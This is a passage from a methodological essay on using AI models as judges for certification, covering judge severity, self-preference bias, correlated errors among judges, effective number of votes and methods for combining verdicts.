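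An evaluator can also test a judge with a change that should affect its judgment. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, inserted single defects into programs accepted in a programming contest, and made harmless edits for comparison. Claude and Gemini were statistically tied at predicting the contest's verdicts, but Claude scored 0.84 on detecting the defects and Gemini 0.75. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore hide a specific weakness.

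### Severity, rankings and pass marks

Suppose two systems deserve scores of 74 and 71, and the pass mark is 70. A judge that is 5 points too strict gives them 69 and 66. The ranking and the gap are unchanged, but both systems fail. Strictness also affects the ranking if different judges mark different systems, or if the judge is stricter with some answers than with others.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 AI judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks. Adding or subtracting the same number of points from every mark doesn't change the correlation, so a certifier that chose a judge by this measure alone would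 not know how severe it was.

On four sets of English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of 11 AI judges was 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people on a matched measure of spread.

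With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in a benchmark where AI agents write research papers. The benchmark's official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had checked whether each paper matched the agent's own records. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. Astra had passed 6 of them, and Opus passed 12. The judges agreed on 22 of the 30 (5 passes and 17 failures).

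On the individual integrity criteria, the judges agreed 81.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38. Kappa for the 30 overall verdicts works out at almost the same value, 0.39. Re-run noise explains little of this, because each judge agreed with itself on at least 93% of criteria when it graded a submission again. Despite the disagreement, both judges put the agents in a similar order, and they ranked the three groups of developers identically:

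| Developer of the agent | Criteria failed, Astra judging | Criteria failed, Opus judging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Opus marked only 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria as failed on average, but a paper had to meet every integrity criterion to pass, and there were about 18 per paper. If a paper has an independent 10% chance of failing each of 18 criteria, it has a 15% chance of passing them all. If the chance of failing each one drops to 5%, the chance of passing them all rises to 40%. An all-or-nothing rule can therefore turn a small difference in how strict judges are into a large difference in pass rates.

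Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, whose failure rate fell by 8.6 points, but this does not establish that it favours its own developer's agents. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the two judges ran in different harnesses. The pattern also depends on the measure. The failure rate of OpenAI's agents started at only 3.5%, so it could not have fallen by 8.6 points, but its proportional fall was larger, at 63% compared with 51% for Anthropic's.

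To measure severity, judges have to mark some of the same items. A many-facet Rasch model, which researchers developed for exams marked by people, then estimates each judge's severity along with the quality of each answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and AI models that rated summaries from 1 to 5. For two neighbouring ratings, c and c + 1, the model is

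log(P(c + 1)/P(c)) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for the higher rating

If one judge is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4, another whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 4 only 27% of the time when deciding between those two ratings. Once the model has estimated each judge's severity, the certifier can remove its effect from the scores.

This correction subtracts one number from all of a judge's marks, so it works only if the judge is equally strict with every answer. *Rating the Raters* (2026) stresses that in the Rasch tradition the data have to fit the model, so the certifier should check this assumption before using the corrected scores. The assumption often fails. On two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were harsher on the better essays, and on another set most judges were harsher on the weaker ones.

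### Separating self-preference from quality

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) drew attention to self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later studies have tried to measure how much of this preference is justified by the quality of the answers.

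A crossed design, in which every judge marks every system, can help. Suppose developers A and B each supply a model to be tested and another to act as judge:

| | A's model | B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| **Judge B** | 74 | 76 | −2 |

Let g be the true quality gap in favour of A's model, and assume that each judge shifts it by the same amount, s, towards its own side. Then g + s = 10 and g − s = −2. Adding the equations gives 2g = 8, so the true gap is 4 points and each judge's shift is 6. If judge B were also 5 points stricter, its marks would be 69 and 71, but it would still put A's model 2 points behind, so the estimates of g and s would not change.

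A simpler measure would compare how each judge marks its own side and its rival. Judge A gives its own side 10 points more and judge B only 2, so A looks five times as biased even though both are equally biased. Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in real data. By the simpler measure, Qwen 2.5 appeared to favour its own family by 16.0 percentage points and Yi 1.5 appeared not to favour its own at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Llama 3.1 by 3.4 and Gemma 2 by 8.4.

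The estimates from a crossed design also have sampling error. If each of the four scores in the example has an independent standard error of 2 points, the estimates of the quality gap and the own-side shift each have a standard error of 2 points too. A 4-point lead would then equal the usual margin of two standard errors, so it would be only borderline evidence that A's model is better.

#### When the biases are unequal

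The example has a unique answer only because it assumes equal bias. Otherwise, the four scores show only that the two shifts add up to 12:

| Judge A's shift | Judge B's shift | True quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | A leads by 8 |
| 6 | 6 | A leads by 4 |
| 10 | 2 | No gap |
| 12 | 0 | B leads by 2 |

All four rows produce the same scores, so a longer test would not show which is right. It is also unsafe to assume that all judges are equally biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Human judges differ too. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) estimated an average bias towards compatriots of 0.71 for South Korean judges in the men's events and −0.12 for Dutch ones, and found good and bad judges in both countries.

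A third judge can settle the question if it is unrelated to both developers. If judge C scores the models 77 and 75, the quality gap is 2 points, judge A's shift is 8 and judge B's is 4. But if C favours A's model by 2 points, the true gap is zero. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the same idea when it subtracts a "gold" judgment from the score a model gives its own answer, so errors in the gold judgment carry over into its measure.

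An answer key is better than a third judge because it gives a fact instead of another opinion. Suppose A's model truly leads by 3 points on questions with known answers, and judge A reports a lead of 11. Judge A's shift is then 8 points, whatever judge B does. But a judge may behave differently when there is no key. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a health benchmark with no key, they compared GPT-5's verdicts with the majority vote of five AI judges, and the ratio was only 1.5. The ratio for code is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failed code.

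#### How much self-preference remains

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used answer keys to separate deserved from harmful self-preference. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on tasks the judge had got wrong itself.

Some of the measured self-preference may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On average, judges' general difficulty with such problems accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

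Judges differ widely around this average. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 22.9 points. Pombal and colleagues also found that GPT-5's preference for its own code mostly persisted when they compared code that was equally hard to judge. Self-preference is often smaller than the early studies suggested, but a certifier cannot assume that it is small for a particular judge.

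Familiar wording may explain part of the remaining bias. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the reduction does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

### Hiding the author

An author's reputation can sway people. In an experiment described in *Pandora's Box*, researchers at the University of Innsbruck invited 3,300 colleagues to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The paper got its highest marks under Smith's name. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see the authors' names were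 more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

The effect is not always large. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts and varied the author's country and university. They found little difference in the ratings. A Nobel laureate's name may be a much stronger signal than a university's.

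A judge's personal connection to the author is a separate source of bias. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* cites Swedish medical grants, where success rates were about 15% higher for applicants with a personal affiliation to committee members. A mathematician who has consulted for an AI company could be similarly biased when marking its model's proofs, even if the company's name has little influence on other markers.

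AI judges also respond to labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of recognisable writing by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

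The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9, while those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. A certifier should remove these labels even when the judge is an AI model, although the style of a real answer may still reveal its author.

### Whether a rival makes a neutral judge

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to mark Claude's answers on a health benchmark, so the judge could not favour its own answers. This is a reasonable argument for using a rival's model as the judge if Claude is the only system under test. If GPT-5.4 also marks OpenAI's models, any preference for its own family's answers affects the comparison.

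People do not always judge their rivals neutrally. *Judging the Judges* (2018) cites a study of the 1984 Olympics in which gymnastics judges favoured athletes from their own country and penalised those athletes' close competitors. An AI model does not necessarily share its developer's commercial motives, so we need to examine how such models behave in practice.

Pombal and colleagues measured judge bias on HealthBench by comparing each judge's scores with those from the five-judge majority vote, then subtracting the judge's average leniency. On this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100. Google's Gemma 3 27B lowered GPT-5's score by 7.5 points, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 1.9, slightly more than the 1.5 points it added to its own.

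The rivals therefore did not all mark GPT-5 down, but the choice of rival could change its score by 9.4 points, about twice the bonus it gave itself. Gemma's low marks need not reflect bias against a competitor, since it is a much weaker model and may have failed to recognise good answers. The reference is not ground truth either, because it includes votes from both Gemma and Claude Sonnet.

A rival's model may also be related to the model it judges. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar training data or train models on one another's outputs. A certifier should treat a rival's model as a judge with an unknown bias, and measure that bias on shared items before relying on it.

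### Limits of the remedies

Excluding related judges is sensible, but it can introduce a new bias. Suppose judges A, B and C each mark every model except their own developer's, and judge A is 6 points stricter than the others. Each of the other developers' models gets one of its two marks from A, which lowers its average by 3 points. Developer A's model is marked only by B and C, so developer A benefits from its own judge's strictness. To avoid this, the certifier can correct for each judge's severity before comparing the models, or use only judges unrelated to any of the competing systems.

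Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different developers reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many model families. The evidence on letting judges reason for longer is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after adding their control, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit on a test of instruction-following.

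Correcting for severity requires trusted marks for some of the items. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to calibrate Nova Lite. This cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. The correction also reproduces any bias in the human marks.

The certifier has to repeat the correction whenever the judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had, so a school that switched versions without recalibrating would have seen a sudden apparent decline in its students' writing. Sunkavalli studied five version changes. For four of them, marking the same 20 essays with both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

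## Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

After choosing its judges and correcting for their severity, a certifier has to decide how many it needs. That depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large juries comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version with these premises:

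- The jury chooses between two options, one of which is correct.
- Every judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.
- The judges' errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong reveals nothing about the others.

If all three hold, each pair of judges added to an odd-sized jury makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%. The chances for four and five are 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine judges, it would be right 90.1% of the time.

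With more than two options, the most popular answer can win without a majority. If judges choose the right label 40% of the time and each of two wrong labels 30%, a large jury will still get the right answer. But if one wrong label attracts 45% of the votes, a larger jury will choose it more often.

When judges are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. A high average accuracy can also hide items that nearly all judges get wrong. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items and 10% of the time on the rest. Their average is 70%, but a majority of five is right only 74.6% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 75%.

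The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem in this example as a tension between independence and competence. One of these two premises fails whether the items are considered by group or all together. Within each group, the judges' errors are independent, but the judges are worse than chance on the misleading group. Across all the items, the judges are better than chance, but their errors have a correlation of 0.57.

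*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) found a similar ceiling for jurors who see the same evidence. As such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if every judge reads the same incomplete summary of a safety test, adding judges cannot restore what the summary left out. Secret voting doesn't solve this, because it only stops the judges from influencing one another.

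The five judges who are right 70% of the time can also show how much correlation reduces the benefit of adding judges. Yang and colleagues use the beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability of being judged correctly, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the judges' average accuracy, p. If the error correlation is r, the distribution's two parameters are ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/r − 1. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.7, the parameters are 0.30 and 0.13, and a majority of five is right 70.6% of the time, only 0.6 percentage points more than a single judge.

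Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. If errors were independent, all five judges would be wrong on 0.2% of the items, and 98.6% of unanimous verdicts would be right. With a correlation of 0.7, all five are wrong on 17.7% of the items, and only 76% of unanimous verdicts are right.

### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the jury's. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance, v, and every pair has the same correlation, r. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of rv each, divided by k²:

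variance of the average = v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, this approaches 1/r, which is therefore a ceiling on the value of adding similar judges.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | None |
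| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. It also requires the correlation between the judges' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of AI judges on three benchmarks, and infers ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes. But scores also correlate when judges correctly recognise the same good answers. Two perfect judges would have a score correlation of 1 and no errors, so the true ceilings may be higher. Accuracy in the study still improved little after the third judge.

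### Nine AI judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured the correlation between errors in a jury of nine AI judges. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, they read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had collected 100 human labels for each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The study used 1,000 items, drawn equally from those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

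The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. A second method, which does not assume that every pair is equally correlated, gave 2.16. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets with 100 human labels per item, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers:

| Test | Jury | Best judge | Jury if errors were independent | Effective votes |
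|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The predictions for independent errors come from simulations that kept each judge's pattern of mistakes. On the three datasets with human labels, the simulations also allowed for items that people find hard. The jury fell 7 to 22 points short of these predictions, and on three of the four tests it did worse than its best member.

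On MNLI, the judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. They were all right on 290 items, and on 29 of the 51 they all chose the same wrong label. The jury therefore reached 319 unanimous verdicts, of which 290, or 90.9%, were right. With independent errors, about 99.98% of unanimous verdicts would have been right. A certifier that sent only split verdicts to a human expert would have missed all 29 mistakes.

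An average group of five judges was worth 1.96 effective votes, and the last four judges added only 0.22. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.56. Removing any one of six judges made the jury slightly more accurate. The largest improvement, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often coincided with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

#### How people compare

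Kohli estimated that groups of people had 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the AI judges. The comparison slightly favours people because the human groups had ten members instead of nine, but by the same formula nine people would still have had about 5.5 votes on MNLI.

The choice of correct answers matters more, because the study counts the most common human label as correct, so an error that most people share becomes the right answer. The study also bases its estimates on labels drawn at random from the pooled answers for each item, which hides any tendency of two particular people to make the same mistakes across items. People may well be more independent than AI judges, but this study probably exaggerates the difference.

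### Asking one model several times

Yang and colleagues found that several verdicts from a single model are barely independent, which limits the value of asking one model repeatedly to save money. They had each model judge the same pairs of answers several times, with settings that made its output vary. On LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore worth less than 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model were worth 1.3 to 1.4.

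The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Since its single-vote accuracy was below 50%, Condorcet's theorem predicts that five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Correlation between the votes mostly prevented this drop, and the small rise may be noise.

The researchers also compared the observed accuracy of such juries with predictions. Those that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs, while the beta-binomial predictions were typically off by 0.8 and 0.4 points. A certifier that knows one judge's accuracy and error correlation can therefore estimate how much repeated votes would improve accuracy before paying for them.

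### Why judges make the same mistakes

Language models from across the industry often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

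These figures show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Error correlation instead measures how often they are wrong together. Both problems affect a jury that picks among several labels, since wrong votes are more likely to win when they all go to the same label. Random choice is also a low baseline, because people too would find some wrong options more tempting than others.

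#### Shared training

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Overlapping training data may explain much of this, but companies rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to check.

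*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models were more similar, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. The paper measures similarity with CAPA, which works like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. CAPA also accounts for the probability that each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

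A stronger jury can still make fewer shared mistakes in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates. If each judge is wrong on 20% of the items and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are both wrong on 8.8% of the items. If two better judges are each wrong on 5% but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong on 3.1%. The better judges are both wrong less often, but the second is less useful as a check because it repeats 62% of the first judge's mistakes, compared with 44% in the weaker jury.

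Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, the key overrated less accurate models because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever the key itself was wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51% on multiple-choice versions of such questions, marked with a key.

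#### Shared prompts and misleading items

Judges who receive the same prompt may misread it in the same way. Kohli rewrote the MNLI prompt and reversed the order of the labels, but the average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. These tests show that the result does not depend on one particular wording, but because all nine judges got the same new version each time, they do not show what would happen if each judge received a different prompt. Yang and colleagues also gave a shared prompt to juries of different models, and those juries did worse than independent errors would predict.

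Some items may mislead every judge because they are hard. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with a similar amount of human disagreement. If hard items were the main cause of the correlation, it should have persisted after the shuffling, but it fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The judges therefore shared difficulties that people mostly did not have. For instance, in 26 of the 51 cases where all nine judges were wrong, the jury labelled the sentences a contradiction.

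### Objections to the nine-judge result

Kohli's comparison with the best judge is unfair to juries in one respect, because nobody knows which judge is best until they have the right answers. Based on the average of the published error rates for MNLI, a judge picked at random would have been right 67.5% of the time. The jury was right 72.0% of the time, 4.5 points more, which makes it a good choice for a certifier that cannot tell the judges apart. The best judge also differed between tests. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench.

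A certifier could use a labelled sample to find the best judge, but this requires many items if the judges perform similarly. The gap between the two best judges on MNLI was 1.7 points. An estimate of that gap from 200 labelled items would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, assuming the jury's average error correlation. A sample of that size could rule out a very poor judge but could not reliably identify the best one.

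Another objection is that some of the jury's errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. For 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the supposedly correct label. Disputed labels can also create a correlation where none exists. Suppose two judges make independent mistakes on 10% of pass-or-fail items, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge appears to be wrong on 14% of the items and both appear to be wrong on 5%, so the measured correlation between their errors is 0.25 even though the true correlation is zero.

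This objection explains part of the result but probably not most of it. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers instead of a human vote, they were worth 1.99.

The limited range of tasks is harder to dismiss. Three of the four tests concern the relationship between short pieces of text, and all of them ask judges to pick from two or three options. A jury that checks a proof or a medical note has more ways to go wrong, so its members may overlook different things, but they may also all miss the same omission. The judges are also no longer the strongest models available, and newer models' errors could be more or less correlated. A certifier should therefore measure the correlation on its own task instead of assuming that nine judges are always worth two votes.

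### What the remedies recover

#### Different model families

Choosing judges from different developers does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But pairs from different families still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, jointly accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

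The formula for joint errors shows that improving judges' accuracy can help more than reducing their correlation. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering their error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Kohli's jury gained little from using seven model families. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini at 0.60, came from different families.

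#### Different evidence or rubrics

Giving judges different evidence could help more, because it removes a shared cause of their errors. To judge whether a medical note is safe, one judge could compare it with a transcript of the visit, another with the patient's earlier records and a third with clinical guidelines. Judges given different evidence or differently worded rubrics must still answer the same final question, or a majority vote among them would mean little.

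A judge with less evidence may be less accurate. In the beta-binomial model, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.2 raises the accuracy of a jury of five judges, each 70% accurate, from 70.6% to 76.5%. If the change also lowers each judge's accuracy to 65%, the jury's accuracy falls to 70.3%, so the certifier gains nothing. Neither Kohli nor Yang and colleagues tested this remedy, so a certifier should try it first on items with known answers.

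#### People and models together

Including people can raise a jury's effective number of votes above the ceiling for AI judges alone. Suppose a certifier replaces two of five AI judges with people. If the three remaining AI judges have the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli found, and every pair that includes a person has a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of votes rises from 1.95 to 2.86, more than any number of the AI judges could provide.

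The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Kohli did not measure how often people and models make the same mistakes, and left mixed juries as an open question. The correlation could be much higher if people see the AI verdicts before they decide.

#### Weighting the votes

Statistical methods try to combine the same votes better. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, works without known correct labels. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. But it assumes that judges err independently given the correct label. If several judges share a mistake, the method may treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

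Kohli compared it with two methods that use labelled items. One gives accurate judges more weight, and the other gives less weight to judges whose errors duplicate those of others:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
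| Weighted by error correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Dawid–Skene closed about a tenth of the gap to the independent prediction on AlphaNLI but made verdicts worse on MNLI. Weighting by correlation closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. None of the methods was reliably better than counting votes.

A newer method, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), does better by trying to model what the judges have in common. It starts from the correlations among the judges' scores and separates links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that influence many judges. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as distortions, such as a shared liking for long answers.

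On six datasets where judges gave numerical scores, CARE had the lowest error every time. Its largest advantage over taking the judges' most common score was 26.8%, on the UltraFeedback dataset. Averaging the scores also did much better than the most common score there, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the average's. On six classification and preference datasets, Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of CARE, and the better one beat all the other methods on five. The choice of version matters, since on the SHP dataset one was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on three of these datasets but was about 15 points less accurate on two others.

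CARE can also resist tricks that fool most judges. A majority vote accepted 67% of wrong answers that used the phrase "Thought process:" to appear correct, while CARE accepted none. But CARE still accepted 37% of wrong answers that used the word "Solution".

CARE depends on quality being the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If length influences them all more, CARE could measure length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of human ratings. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other weighting methods, but did not test this. No weighting of the votes can reveal an error in a proof that every judge has missed.

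#### Limiting the damage from a faulty judge

The RoPoLL method from Acharya and colleagues protects against a different problem, in which a minority of judges produce wildly wrong scores. On one multilingual test, for example, the software could not read 33% of the smallest judge's responses and recorded zeros instead, which would lower an ordinary average.

RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median. If judges score an answer on several qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, each judge's scores form a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points, so one distant point has limited influence. When the researchers replaced 30% of individual judges' scores with random extremes, a jury of three had about 19% less error with the geometric median than with the average. Without such corruption, the geometric median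 was at most 6.4% worse. It therefore protects against a broken judge with little loss of accuracy, but it does not help when most judges share an error, because it then lies close to the wrong scores.

### Measuring the correlation

A certifier can measure error correlation by giving its judges items with known answers. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 items. The certifier can then publish the estimate beside the number of judges, so readers don't mistake nine correlated votes for nine independent ones.

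Gorbett and colleagues show how to prove that judges share at least some errors, even when the correct answers are unknown. The certifier asks each judge separately about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

This check gives a minimum for shared errors, and the true figure may be much higher. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, but they both accept the true claim as well in only 6 of those. The check finds the 6 and misses the other 4, where at least one judge rejects the true claim. Judges trained to answer consistently rarely contradict themselves, so the check can find almost nothing even when they share many errors.

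## How much the verdict depends on which panel sat

A certifier normally seats one panel and publishes its result. Another panel, chosen in the same way and just as competent, would probably have given a somewhat different score. Panel variance measures how much the score would vary between such panels. It matters most near a pass mark, where a small difference can reverse the decision.

### Why two panels differ

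*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, provides terms for unwanted variation between people who judge the same cases. In the examples, judges mark a system's answers from 0 to 100.

| Source of variation | Term in *Noise* | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Level noise | One judge averages 66 and another 74 on the same answers | Compare the judges' averages |
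| A judge's own view of particular items | Pattern noise | Two judges have the same average, but one forgives missing sources and the other forgives bad arithmetic | Compare their marks item by item after correcting for severity |
| Change from day to day | Occasion noise | A judge gives an answer 60 on Monday and 75 on Friday | Have the judge mark the same answer again |

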